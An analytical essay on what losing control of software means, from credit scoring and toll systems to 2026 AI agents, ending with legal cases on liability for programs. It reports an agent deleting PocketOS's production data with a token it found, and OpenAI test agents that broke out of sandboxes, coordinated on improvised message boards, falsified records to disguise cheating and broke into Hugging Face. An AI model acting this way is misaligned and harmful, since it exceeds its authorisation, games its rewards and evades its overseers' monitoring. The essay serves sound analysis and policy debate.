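This definition concerns what people can get done, whether or not they do it by commanding a machine. In one of their examples, a farmer who can't cook goes hungry after an excellent harvest. People can therefore lose control because of software without the software gaining any. If AI-generated fake evidence swamps a court, the judges may no longer be able to reach sound verdicts, even though no machine is running the court.

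### The four conditions for control

Chin and colleagues list four conditions for being in control. For example, an office manager who wants to keep a building between 18°C and 22°C needs all four.

She has to be able to set the goal and change it later. She can't do this if the controls are behind a locked panel, or if the tenants must agree on a temperature and never do. Nobody can change the goal of the corporate bot in Suarez's example, because the only employee who knew its password died, though the bot may still do its old job perfectly.

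The building also needs a working control loop, which repeats three steps: sensing, decision-making and intervention. A break at any step stops the loop from working. A thermometer next to a radiator gives false readings, a badly wired controller turns the heating off when the room is cold, and a boiler without fuel produces no heat. The Morris worm's author had almost no control loop, because he could see the worm's effects on the network but could not send instructions to its copies.

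The third condition is "requisite variety", a term from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A system's responses must be varied, strong and quick enough to deal with whatever its surroundings produce. A small heater can't keep a house warm in a blizzard, and neither can a powerful one if its thermostat takes readings too rarely. If 12 kinds of complaint each need a different remedy, a help desk with three standard replies can resolve at most three kinds, however hard its staff work. Equifax created this sort of problem by routinely turning each customer's dispute into one or two numeric codes.

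Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A large boiler capped at half power is in practice a small boiler. Similarly, a company may be able to disconnect a faulty program and still lose control of it because nobody has the authority or the courage to do so.

Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goal of the whole. If one contractor sets the heating to keep the building above 22°C and another sets the cooling to keep it below 20°C, both machines will work properly but counteract each other all day. The problem is harder when the parts are people. A delivery company can't set its drivers' goals directly, so it uses rules and bonuses to make them want parcels to arrive on time.

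The last two conditions often conflict. A driver with more freedom can find a way around a closed road, but can also do more things that the company doesn't want. Wiener noticed an extreme form of this conflict in slavery. A slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". The conflict doesn't arise with a toll table or a scorecard, because neither needs to be resourceful.

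### Who lost control, and at what level?

A statement that "people have lost control" is incomplete until it names the people and the goal. Chin and colleagues' rule is to always ask who is in control and at what level. One party may lose control while another keeps it, and a person may fail at a small goal but still control the larger goal it serves. In their example, a delivery company does not choose when a driver changes gear, but it still controls its deliveries.

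The table applies the three definitions to cases from earlier sections. The second column uses Somani and colleagues' definition, the third uses the scale from *The Loss of Control Playbook*, and the fourth uses Chin and colleagues' definition.

| Case | Has a general-purpose AI escaped oversight? | How severe and lasting is it? | Who can no longer set goals and reliably reach them? |
|---|---|---|---|
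| A driver who keeps getting someone else's toll bills | No | Deviation | The driver, if complaints don't stop the bills. The toll agency mostly still can |
| A borrower whose bank refuses her a loan | No | Deviation | The borrower, if she could repay but can't find out what to change. The bank still can |
| Knight's operators | No | Deviation | Knight, for about 45 minutes. The market's regulators still could |
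| Society at large | Only if such an AI exists and people fail to constrain it | Bounded if people could recover, strict if they never could | Most people, if they can no longer choose shared goals and achieve them |

The refused borrower is the least obvious case of lost control. Chin and colleagues' definition covers only plausibly attainable goals, so someone who could never repay the loan has not lost control when the bank refuses it. A borrower who could repay it, and who learns that lowering her credit card balances would get her approved, can change her plan and try again. If nobody will tell her why she was refused, her control loop fails at the sensing step. On this account, a right to an explanation restores some control even when the decision stays the same.

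Failing at a low-level goal can also endanger a higher one. Knight failed only at sending the orders its customers wanted, but it lost so much that it needed emergency money from investors within days, and another trading firm, Getco, took it over in 2013. A toll agency that sends a wrong bill has also failed at a low-level goal, but the error doesn't threaten its larger goal of collecting money for the road.

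The fourth column includes many cases in which nobody has lost control of the software. For the dispute about bots, it is more useful to say that people have lost control of a program only when those responsible for it can no longer reliably make it serve their goals, correct it or stop it. By this narrower definition, Morris lost control of his worm and Knight briefly lost control of its router, but the toll agency and the bank have not lost control of their programs. The driver and the borrower never controlled those programs, and their complaint is that they have too little say over the organisations that do.

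### Does automation hand power to a few?

Suarez feared a despotism in which control passes to a small group who own and understand the software. This is easy to confuse with control passing to the software itself, because the people affected see the same automatic refusal in both cases.

One way to tell these cases apart is to ask who could change the program. If the bank's managers could lower the cut-off score, they have the power. In the lost-password case nobody could, so control has disappeared without passing to anyone. Control would pass fully to software only if the program chose its own goals and people couldn't overrule it, and neither a scorecard nor a toll system does that.

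Credit scoring and tolls give some support to Suarez's claim of rule by a few. Most American lenders use formulas from a single firm, so a change to one of those formulas could affect millions of people who had no part in the decision. But that firm does not set the banks' cut-offs, and outsiders such as the European court and Florida's governor have intervened in these industries. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that automation moves power from individuals to organisations.

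The small group who understand the system may not include its owners. Minnesota's transport department had the right to change its toll program, but to change it well, the department needed details that a vendor held.

### Why rulers have needed other people

*Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) describes how the American critic Lewis Mumford argued in 1964 that automation might help a despot. Mumford thought that large, centralised systems had always had one serious weakness, their dependence on people who were "resistant and sometimes actively disobedient", and that automation would remove it.

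Replacing clerks with a program could weaken a check on government, because fewer people are in a position to object. Suppose a government wants to send out demands for money that its own lawyers believe to be unlawful. To use invented numbers, if the job takes 1,000 clerks, and each has a 1% chance of refusing or telling a newspaper, the chance that none of them does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If ten programmers can do the same job, and each is as likely to object, the chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. This calculation exaggerates the protection that clerks provide because it treats each person's decision as independent. Clerks watch what their colleagues do, and many governments have found plenty who obey.

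Mumford also believed that such a system, which he called the "megamachine", would escape the control of the "technical and managerial elites" in charge of it. This combines both of Suarez's dangers, but the two conflict, because people who have lost control of a system cannot use it to rule. They could still benefit from it. The managers of a bank, for example, might profit from automated lending for years after dismissing everyone who knew how to judge a loan without it. They would have power over borrowers but would find it hard to lend in any other way.

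He proposed cutting such systems back until people could intervene. He admired the astronaut John Glenn, who insisted on flying his spacecraft by hand when its automatic control began to malfunction. Glenn could do that because he was a trained pilot and his spacecraft had manual controls. An organisation that keeps an off switch but loses the skills to do the work itself can stop the system but can't take over from it as Glenn did.

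*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument about dependence to all of society. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives both a reason to serve people. If AI gradually takes over the work, that reason weakens, even if no AI system ever disobeys an order or tries to seize power. In Chin and colleagues' summary, the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from what people want, until people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". A rough comparison is a state that lives on oil revenue and so needs its citizens' taxes and goodwill less.

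People could lose control of software even if every program works as intended. Each manager who replaces a department with software could be making a sensible decision and could reverse it the following week. Reversing it later might be expensive, because competitors have also automated and the former staff have left. Every program would still have a known owner and an off switch, but people as a whole could have lost the ability to choose a different arrangement.

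The argument depends heavily on the claim that institutions serve people because institutions need people's work. Retired people are evidence against this. They do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies take great care not to offend them, because they vote. If influence comes from votes, people might keep theirs in a largely automated economy. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners' votes count in countries where people still staff the courts, the police and the army, and that nobody knows how long elections would bind a government that needed none of those people. Neither side can settle this from past societies, since none has automated most of its work.

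The bots of 2008 were far from making human labour unnecessary. Toll systems replaced toll collectors, and scorecards replaced some of the judgment of loan officers, but the organisations that used them still depended on thousands of employees and on customers with wages. Kulveit and colleagues explain better than Suarez how the despotism he feared could arise, but their explanation applies to AI that can replace most workers.

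### Would every institution count as out of control?

People have complained about uncontrollable systems since long before computers, often meaning a government department or a market. In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argues that all three reduce the world to a few standard inputs, such as bits, entries on a form or prices, and then look for patterns in them. This lets them handle more information than any individual could, but it also makes them rigid and hard to understand. Danzig lists the risk of losing control among the "familiar attributes of bureaucracies and markets".

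Danzig therefore expects the most immediate problems to come from the way bureaucracies and markets use machines. Robodebt and the Flash Crash are both examples of such problems. In Robodebt, a government department adopted a crude rule, and software let it apply the rule to hundreds of thousands of people. In the Flash Crash, trading programs amplified the panic selling that human traders had always been capable of.

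But the resemblance also supports an objection to broad definitions, which is that a term covering almost everything can't be used to warn people about anything in particular. If people lose control whenever an institution stops them from reaching their goals, then a slow passport office and a rise in the price of bread are both losses of control. Chin and colleagues come close to accepting this when they say that some control is lost whenever any of their four conditions fails, and that nobody ever has complete control.

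Their definition is narrower than this suggests. It doesn't count delegation as a loss of control. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep, and a citizen can rely on a passport office without supervising its clerks. The definition also requires the person complaining of lost control to name a goal that was plausibly attainable. A traveller who can't get a passport in time for a funeral has such a goal, but a buyer who wants bread to stay at last year's price whatever happens to the harvest probably doesn't.

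Some critics make the opposite complaint, that control of society was always an illusion. Chin and colleagues discuss two social theorists, Watson and Brezovec, who argue that outsiders can disturb a political system but never command it, and who recommend watching how the system works and shaping its conditions. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they mean by control. The reply is fair, but it shows how little influence is enough to count as control under their definition. A government that nudges an economy in roughly the direction it wants would be partly in control, and so would a program's owner who could influence it only through incentives.

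For society, "less control than before" is therefore a more useful claim than "out of control", because people can check it. They can compare how long it takes to correct an official mistake, how many people can overrule a decision, and whether anyone could still do the work if the software stopped. Some of these comparisons would favour well-regulated software, since a loan applicant in 1950 had no right to correct their file or to be told why they were refused.

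Drawing on the history of bureaucracies, Danzig thinks that software that changes over time needs the kind of continuous checking that organisations give junior officials, whom they put on probation, audit, and promote or remove according to the results. Engineers usually test a machine before accepting it and then trust it. Danzig also points out that societies developed their controls on bureaucracies and markets over centuries, and will have far less time to do so for machines. Legislatures and regulators therefore face Wiener's problem on a larger scale, in the position of the driver who sees the wall.

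## Are the AI agents of 2026 different from earlier bots?

People wrote every number in Minnesota's toll tables, and anyone can check a scorecard by hand. An AI agent, by contrast, uses methods that nobody wrote down. It is a language model run in a loop with tools, and it chooses each step after reading the result of the last one.

### How an agent works

Suppose an accountant asks an agent why May's payroll cost $4,000 more than April's. The program that runs the loop gives the model the question and a list of tools. The model produces text that names a tool and specifies what to do with it. The program passes this request to the tool, adds the result to the text so far, and gives it all back to the model.

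| Round | What the model's output requests | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A list of the payroll files | The names of 14 files |
| 2 | The contents of the April and May files | Two tables of payments |
| 3 | A comparison, using a short program that the model has just written | One employee received $4,000 twice in May |
| 4 | Nothing more. It gives the accountant the answer and marks the task as done | The loop ends |

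The tools and the program that runs the loop are ordinary software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers that carry out the actions its models choose. The model is unusual because no programmer told it to compare two months' files when a total looks wrong. It learned methods like this from an enormous amount of text, and reinforcement learning then strengthened whatever earned a reward on practice tasks.

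The difference matters most when something goes wrong. If the May file is locked, a hand-written program will stop with an error message unless its programmer foresaw the problem. An agent's model will produce another step, which might be to ask the accountant for help, look for a copy of the file, or use a password that somebody left in another folder. Training and instructions make some of these steps more likely, but nobody can tell from the model's numbers which one it will choose.

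The accountant could add an instruction never to open locked files. The instruction becomes part of the text the model reads, which makes the agent less likely to open one but doesn't prevent it. Minnesota's $8 maximum is a firmer limit because the toll program has no way to set a higher price. Limiting an agent that firmly requires building the limit into its tools, for example by giving the agent an account that can't open the file.

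### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In late April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's live database and recent backups in nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

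According to Crane's account, as summarised on bubbles.town, the agent was doing a routine job in a test version of the system when it found a login credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, using an access token (a password for programs) that it had found in an unrelated file. The token was meant for managing web addresses, but Railway also accepted it for deleting live data and didn't ask for confirmation. Railway kept the backups on the same volume, so the agent deleted those too.

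Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reported that PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup until Railway restored the rest of its data from off-site copies. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

In the post, Crane blames "systemic failures" at two vendors, and much of the damage came from ordinary design errors. A tired employee with the same token could have deleted the same data. But no design error explains why the agent responded to a mismatched credential by searching for another one and deleting data instead of stopping to ask.

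The written "confession" doesn't explain it either. When asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it said it had broken. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised readers to be skeptical of some of the details because they came from the chatbot. A model asked to explain an action generates a plausible explanation from the text in front of it, which may not match the actual cause. If the list is accurate, though, the agent acted despite having rules against what it did.

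### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour.

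The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each task identifies a flaw in a program, and the agent must use it to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox meant to keep it off the internet and out of contact with the others. OpenAI left off safeguards that are in the models its customers use, in order to measure the agents' full ability.

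ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the named flaw, which makes those tasks impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents communicated through a service for installing software, which their sandboxes shared. The dates below come from OpenAI.

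| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin leaving messages for one another, and an internal team notices some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 6 July | The service fails under the agents' activity, and OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes the messages |
| 8 July | Agents in the resumed tests set up a new message board |
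| 10 to 13 July | Agents find Hugging Face users' credentials online and break in, until Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 19 to 21 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises another alert, and OpenAI traces the activity, informs Hugging Face and tells the public |

About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

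The agents divided up the work. One had the same task as the agent that started the board, but a much larger computing budget. It took over the first agent's notes and sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared equipment, and they began signing messages cryptographically after one accidentally posted under another's name. Agents often followed these conventions sensibly, but not always. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when none replied.

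Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and couldn't run the main model themselves. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the inquiry didn't cover the earlier training or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. They had too many records to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The message counts are probably sound, since they come directly from the board, but the findings about motives deserve less trust.

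### What were the agents after?

The evidence about the agents' motives comes mainly from their "chains of thought", the text a model generates before it chooses an action. Here, "the agent believed X" means that X appeared in its chain of thought and that its actions were consistent with X.

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's data. According to Wijk and colleagues, however, the agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their records and fail them for not using the named flaw. Hundreds of agents therefore looked for ways to make cheating look legitimate, including falsifying their own records. They attacked Hugging Face mostly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

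OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had, so the attack could not have improved its score.

The analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. In its own statement, OpenAI still names looking up solutions online as a primary cause. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because most agents gave both reasons and the investigators had no time to check the classifications.

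Some agents also put their own tasks at risk to help others. One volunteered for an experiment that might permanently crash its sandbox. It never reported back, and within about ten minutes other agents were posting warnings not to repeat the experiment. Several of these volunteers had already concluded that they would fail their tasks, so they had little to lose by helping, though that doesn't explain why they helped.

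The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", and another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. When one agent suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking people into giving access), although both were using computers that agents had broken into. A search of the records found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

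OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and attributed it to four behaviours in the models: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. It found that training had strengthened some of these behaviours. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored and copied it, and the training procedure rewarded the result.

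### Do agents go rogue?

The word "rogue" soon became common in news coverage. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* used it in a headline about PocketOS, and The New York Times wrote of "A.I. bots going rogue" at Hugging Face.

Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics at Georgia Tech, objected in Mapping Ignorance's *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (2026) that only humans go rogue. He thinks the word "rogue" suggests that the companies could have done little to control their agents, when they could have done a lot. He argues that we should expect a program to pursue every option that might reach its goal if nobody specifies what it may not do. He named the problem after *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a computer plays a war game that nearly starts a real nuclear war.

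OpenAI's own account gives him good evidence about control. Its staff missed two early warnings and ran the test without safeguards the company already had. In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI repeated such tests with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' models get, and the models' tendency to break into outside systems fell more than a hundredfold. If the same reduction applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain. The real number might be lower, since many agents joined the attack because others had.

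Desai's description of the agents fits less well. OpenAI had stated a limit when it instructed the agents to use only the named flaw and told them that any other approach would fail. Desai could correctly reply that a sentence in a prompt is a weak limit, but then the problem is that the software didn't reliably follow its specification. The agents also didn't pursue every option, since they vetoed the email. And a program that pursues a fixed objective has no reason to crash its own run to help programs with different tasks.

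Like Desai, Glyn Moody dislikes the word "rogue", but he draws a more worried conclusion. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), he called it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues, then described three incidents he found serious. The first was the Hugging Face attack. In the second, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board and imitated its administrator's account. In the third, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several human identities to get malicious code approved in a public software project. Moody also reported that researchers were increasingly calling for AI development to slow down.

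Cotra was one of the worried researchers. Techdirt quotes her as saying that she had expected a few agents to have escaped and stolen the answers. Instead she found 1,200 agents, in large teams, pursuing a goal she hadn't guessed. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get", and said that this was her personal view. The investigation supports her on the scale of the coordination, but it can't support her forecast, because we can't tell from one incident how much warning people will get before the next.

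*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong written from the same viewpoint, argued that OpenAI mistakenly thinks its problem is "mostly prosaic" and can be solved with better security and monitoring.

Part of this dispute is about the word "rogue", which can mean that a program has turned against its owner, or only that it is acting outside its owner's limits without the owner's knowledge. There is little evidence that the agent turned against its owner. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The second meaning accurately describes what happened in July 2026. It is also compatible with Desai's main point, because a company can be to blame for software that it failed to watch.

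### The earlier tests applied to these agents

The toll program on Interstate 394 was the most agent-like of the older bots, so it makes a useful comparison.

| Test | Toll program | OpenAI's agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it act over time? | Yes | Yes, many for several days |
| Does it act so as to affect what it later senses? | Yes | Yes, for example by asking questions to get answers |
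| Does it adapt if its actions have different effects? | No, people have to rewrite its tables | Often, within a single run |
| Do goals and beliefs predict it better than its mechanism does? | Barely, if at all | Yes |
| Does it choose or revise its own methods or goals? | Neither | Its methods, and to some extent its goals |

The third row needs a qualification, because training had fixed the models' numbers before the test began, and Kenton and colleagues would generally not count a fixed policy as an agent by itself. But this policy takes everything the agent has read as input, including reports of what failed, so its behaviour can change while its numbers stay the same. When Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, some agents recorded that the credentials no longer worked, and others waited. The cleanest version of the test would have been to tell the agents that the flag alone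 was enough and see whether they still attacked, but nobody ran it.

Dennett's test gives the clearest result. The agents kept working for days after they had the right answer, which makes sense only if they believed in a scorer that didn't exist. Given that belief and the goal of passing, their behaviour is fairly predictable. No one could have got this explanation by studying the model's numbers. Moody is right that human words can mislead, but avoiding them altogether in this case would make the events harder to understand. Using them doesn't imply that the agents had feelings or resented OpenAI.

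Unlike any of the older bots, these agents were also autonomous in the strong sense. They devised their own methods, and some set aside their assigned tasks to work on the group's projects. But OpenAI had supplied the original goal, and everything the agents added came from trying to meet it.

Whether the agents had a bug depends on the specification used to judge them. They departed from their written instructions, so by that standard they malfunctioned. But training had rewarded results, sometimes including results obtained by breaking in. By that standard, the agents worked well and the reward was a bad specification, a design error like Robodebt's. However, officials had chosen Robodebt's rule and could read it, while nobody at OpenAI chose to reward break-ins.

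### What a patch can repair

Many of the causes at OpenAI were ordinary, and engineers could deal with them in ordinary ways.

| Cause | Kind of fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in the shared service and at Hugging Face | Bugs | Correct the code |
| Many sandboxes using the same login | Design error | Stop sharing it |
| Tasks that nobody could solve | Design error in the test | Remove them, or reward agents for reporting them |
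| Staff who saw warnings and didn't stop the test | Human error | Set rules for who must act, and how fast |
| Looking for ways around obstacles, using improvised channels and adopting other agents' goals | Learned behaviour | Retrain the model, then measure whether the behaviour has become rarer |

Events in early July show why the last row differs from the others. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the route that agents had used to take over the shared service, removed the login they shared, and wiped their messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board by a different method and were back on the internet. When Equifax corrected its faulty date, the wrong scores stopped because the scoring program had no tendency to produce them some other way. OpenAI's models had learned to look for routes, so they found another after OpenAI closed the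 first.

OpenAI says the main model was being trained during the weeks when the first message board existed, and that the habit of using improvised channels probably grew out of legitimate training in teamwork. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't identify anything an engineer could delete. The company is now rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken and training them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

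Engineers can check whether this has worked by running the retrained agent many times and counting how often it breaks out. If it never breaks out in 1,000 runs, they can be fairly confident that its true rate is below 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no case would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. But a rate of 0.3% would still mean about 90 breakouts in 30,000 runs. The estimate also holds only for conditions like those in the test. An agent that behaves well alone might behave differently after reading messages from a hundred others, as many did in July.

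### Suarez's bots and these agents

In 2008 Stray doubted that bots could modify themselves. The agents of 2026 didn't change their own models either, but they wrote new programs, shared them, and passed unfinished work to successors when their runs were ending. Stray also warned that vetting programs one at a time can't reveal what they will do together, and this has held up very well. Testing any one agent alone would have missed the division of labour that made the attack so large.

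The Hugging Face break-in gives little support to Suarez's claim that bots need not be smart to be dangerous, since only very capable agents could have done it. The incidents also don't change anything about the bots he listed. A scorecard that can't open a credit file returns no score and doesn't look for another way in. A bank or a road agency would face the new problems only if it gave the work to agents.

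People could also still shut the agents off. OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day its monitoring triggered an alert, and Hugging Face had shut the agents out six days earlier without knowing whose they were. The failure was in Wiener's first step, noticing. The new message board ran on OpenAI's own computers for 11 days while the people in charge of security didn't understand what it was. The company says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' chains of thought, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be so, but this incident is an easy test for the monitoring because OpenAI improved it after studying what happened.

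Nobody at PocketOS could have read an alert, understood it and intervened within nine seconds. The data would have been safe only if someone had limited what the token could do or stored the backups separately before the agent started work.

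## Does calling software an agent change who answers for it?

Lawyers used the word "agent" long before computer scientists did, for someone with authority to act for another person, the "principal". An estate agent, for example, sells a house for its owner. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, takes the usual American test from the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of case law. Both sides must agree, if only through their conduct, that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A legal agent therefore differs from Franklin and Graesser's autonomous agents, which pursue their own agenda rather than someone else's.

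A program can't currently be a legal agent because it isn't a person who could agree to anything, own money or appear in court. The Restatement treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. A contract that a human agent makes within their authority binds the principal, and an employer often has to pay for harm that an employee does at work. Calling someone an agent in law therefore usually gives an injured person somebody else to sue. But in ordinary speech, calling software an agent can suggest that the software made a choice and its owner had nothing to do with it.

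### The insurer's computer

Companies were blaming their computers by the early 1970s. Alfred Bockhorst of Kansas let his State Farm car insurance lapse in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium and told State Farm's local agent what had happened. The agent forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment. A computer at the regional office then issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. that day, before the accident.

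More than a month later, State Farm told Bockhorst that the policy did not cover him. Under Kansas law, a company gave up its right to deny coverage only if it knew the facts and intended to give up that right. State Farm argued that it had no such intent because the notice came from the "unimaginative processes of a computer".

In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Bockhorst* (1972), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, required the company to honor the policy. Several employees had known about the accident by 6 October, before the notice went out on the 10th. The court wrote that a computer follows its programmers' directions, and "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault". Because the judges found that State Farm's staff had the necessary knowledge and intention, they did not have to decide what sort of thing the computer was.

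The Uniform Law Commission's 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person reviewing what it does. That covers most bots. Two electronic agents can make a contract between their users even if no individual knew about it. The Act's official commentary calls an electronic agent a "tool" of the person who uses it, and the contract binds that person whichever word is used. The commentary also says that programs might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and it leaves courts to deal with that.

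### Two programs and a price 250 times too high

State Farm's employees knew about the accident, but sometimes no human knows what the programs are doing until they have finished. In April 2017 Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing offers. The program could no longer fetch outside prices, so it stopped making new offers, and over six days the existing offers ran low.

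On 19 April the exchange's software calculated from the nearly empty list that two customers could no longer repay the ether (a cryptocurrency) they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The only offers left came from a program owned by B2C2, an English trading firm, and were priced at about 10 bitcoin per ether when the market price was about 0.04. The customers bought 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for about 3,093 bitcoin. One of them had only about 13.5 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

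Quoine's main defence was mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side knew the other was mistaken about a fundamental term, and a court may sometimes set it aside if that side should have known but didn't. But no person knew about the trades when they went through, so the courts had to decide whose knowledge counted.

At trial, Quoine asked the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) to treat the programs as legal agents of the firms that used them. The judge declined to say what the legal relationship was. He wrote that the programs had "no mind of their own" and compared them to a kitchen blender. Unlike a cook using a blender, a trading firm's staff may not know what their program is doing when it trades, because they may be asleep, so the judge considered what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the relevant code. Oxford Law Blogs (2019) pointed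 out that this was essentially what Quoine had wanted from its agency argument, so rejecting the label made little difference.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal upheld the contracts by four votes to one. The majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he was trying to exploit that. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had chosen the price of 10 to ensure the program always had a number to work with and to protect the firm if something very unusual happened. He had not considered how Quoine's customers might be forced to buy. The majority said that anything he learned later, up to the moment of the trade, would also count, but he had learned nothing relevant.

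Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought that any human trader who saw the trades would have recognised a fundamental error. B2C2 evidently did, since it sent Quoine an email the next morning with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades. The majority called it artificial to imagine a human check that both sides had chosen to do without. Undoing automated trades also poses a practical problem, because B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges.

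### Would this work for a learned program?

Both courts relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* contrasts such programs with machine-learned ones whose output may vary, and traces each step of a deterministic program to a decision by its programmer.

This combines two properties that can occur separately, being deterministic and following a rule that a person picked. The courts' reasoning depends on the second. Suppose B2C2 had trained a neural network on past trades, and the network had offered ether at 10 bitcoin when the list of orders emptied. With no randomness in its calculations, the network would give the same price every time and so be deterministic. But a court would learn nothing by asking why the programmer chose 10, because nobody chose it.

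Parts of the appeal ruling could still apply to a learned program. The majority counted the knowledge of anyone running the program as well as the programmer's, and did not require either to foresee the exact mistake. "Programmers are not expected to be prophets", it wrote, but they might foresee a type of mistake. If a trading firm saw from its records that its model made most of its profits from other people's typing errors, and left the model running for that reason, a court could hold this against the firm without knowing how the model worked. Mance's approach would be even easier to apply, because it depends on how the trade would look to a person, not on anything inside the program.

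A program trained on data makes it harder to find a human decision behind a particular output, whether or not the program has anything like a mind. The trial judge expected further legal development for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own", but the law may need to develop before then.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Some legal claims don't require anybody to have known or intended anything. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its reply, customers could apply for the discount after travelling, within 90 days of buying the ticket. The reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

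Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called that "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the website, and the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt won C$812.02, including interest and fees. (The tribunal undercounted the ticket prices by C$10, so people make errors of this kind too.)

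Air Canada's argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, because a company is ordinarily responsible for what its staff tell customers. Calling the chatbot an agent in the legal sense would also have made the airline responsible.

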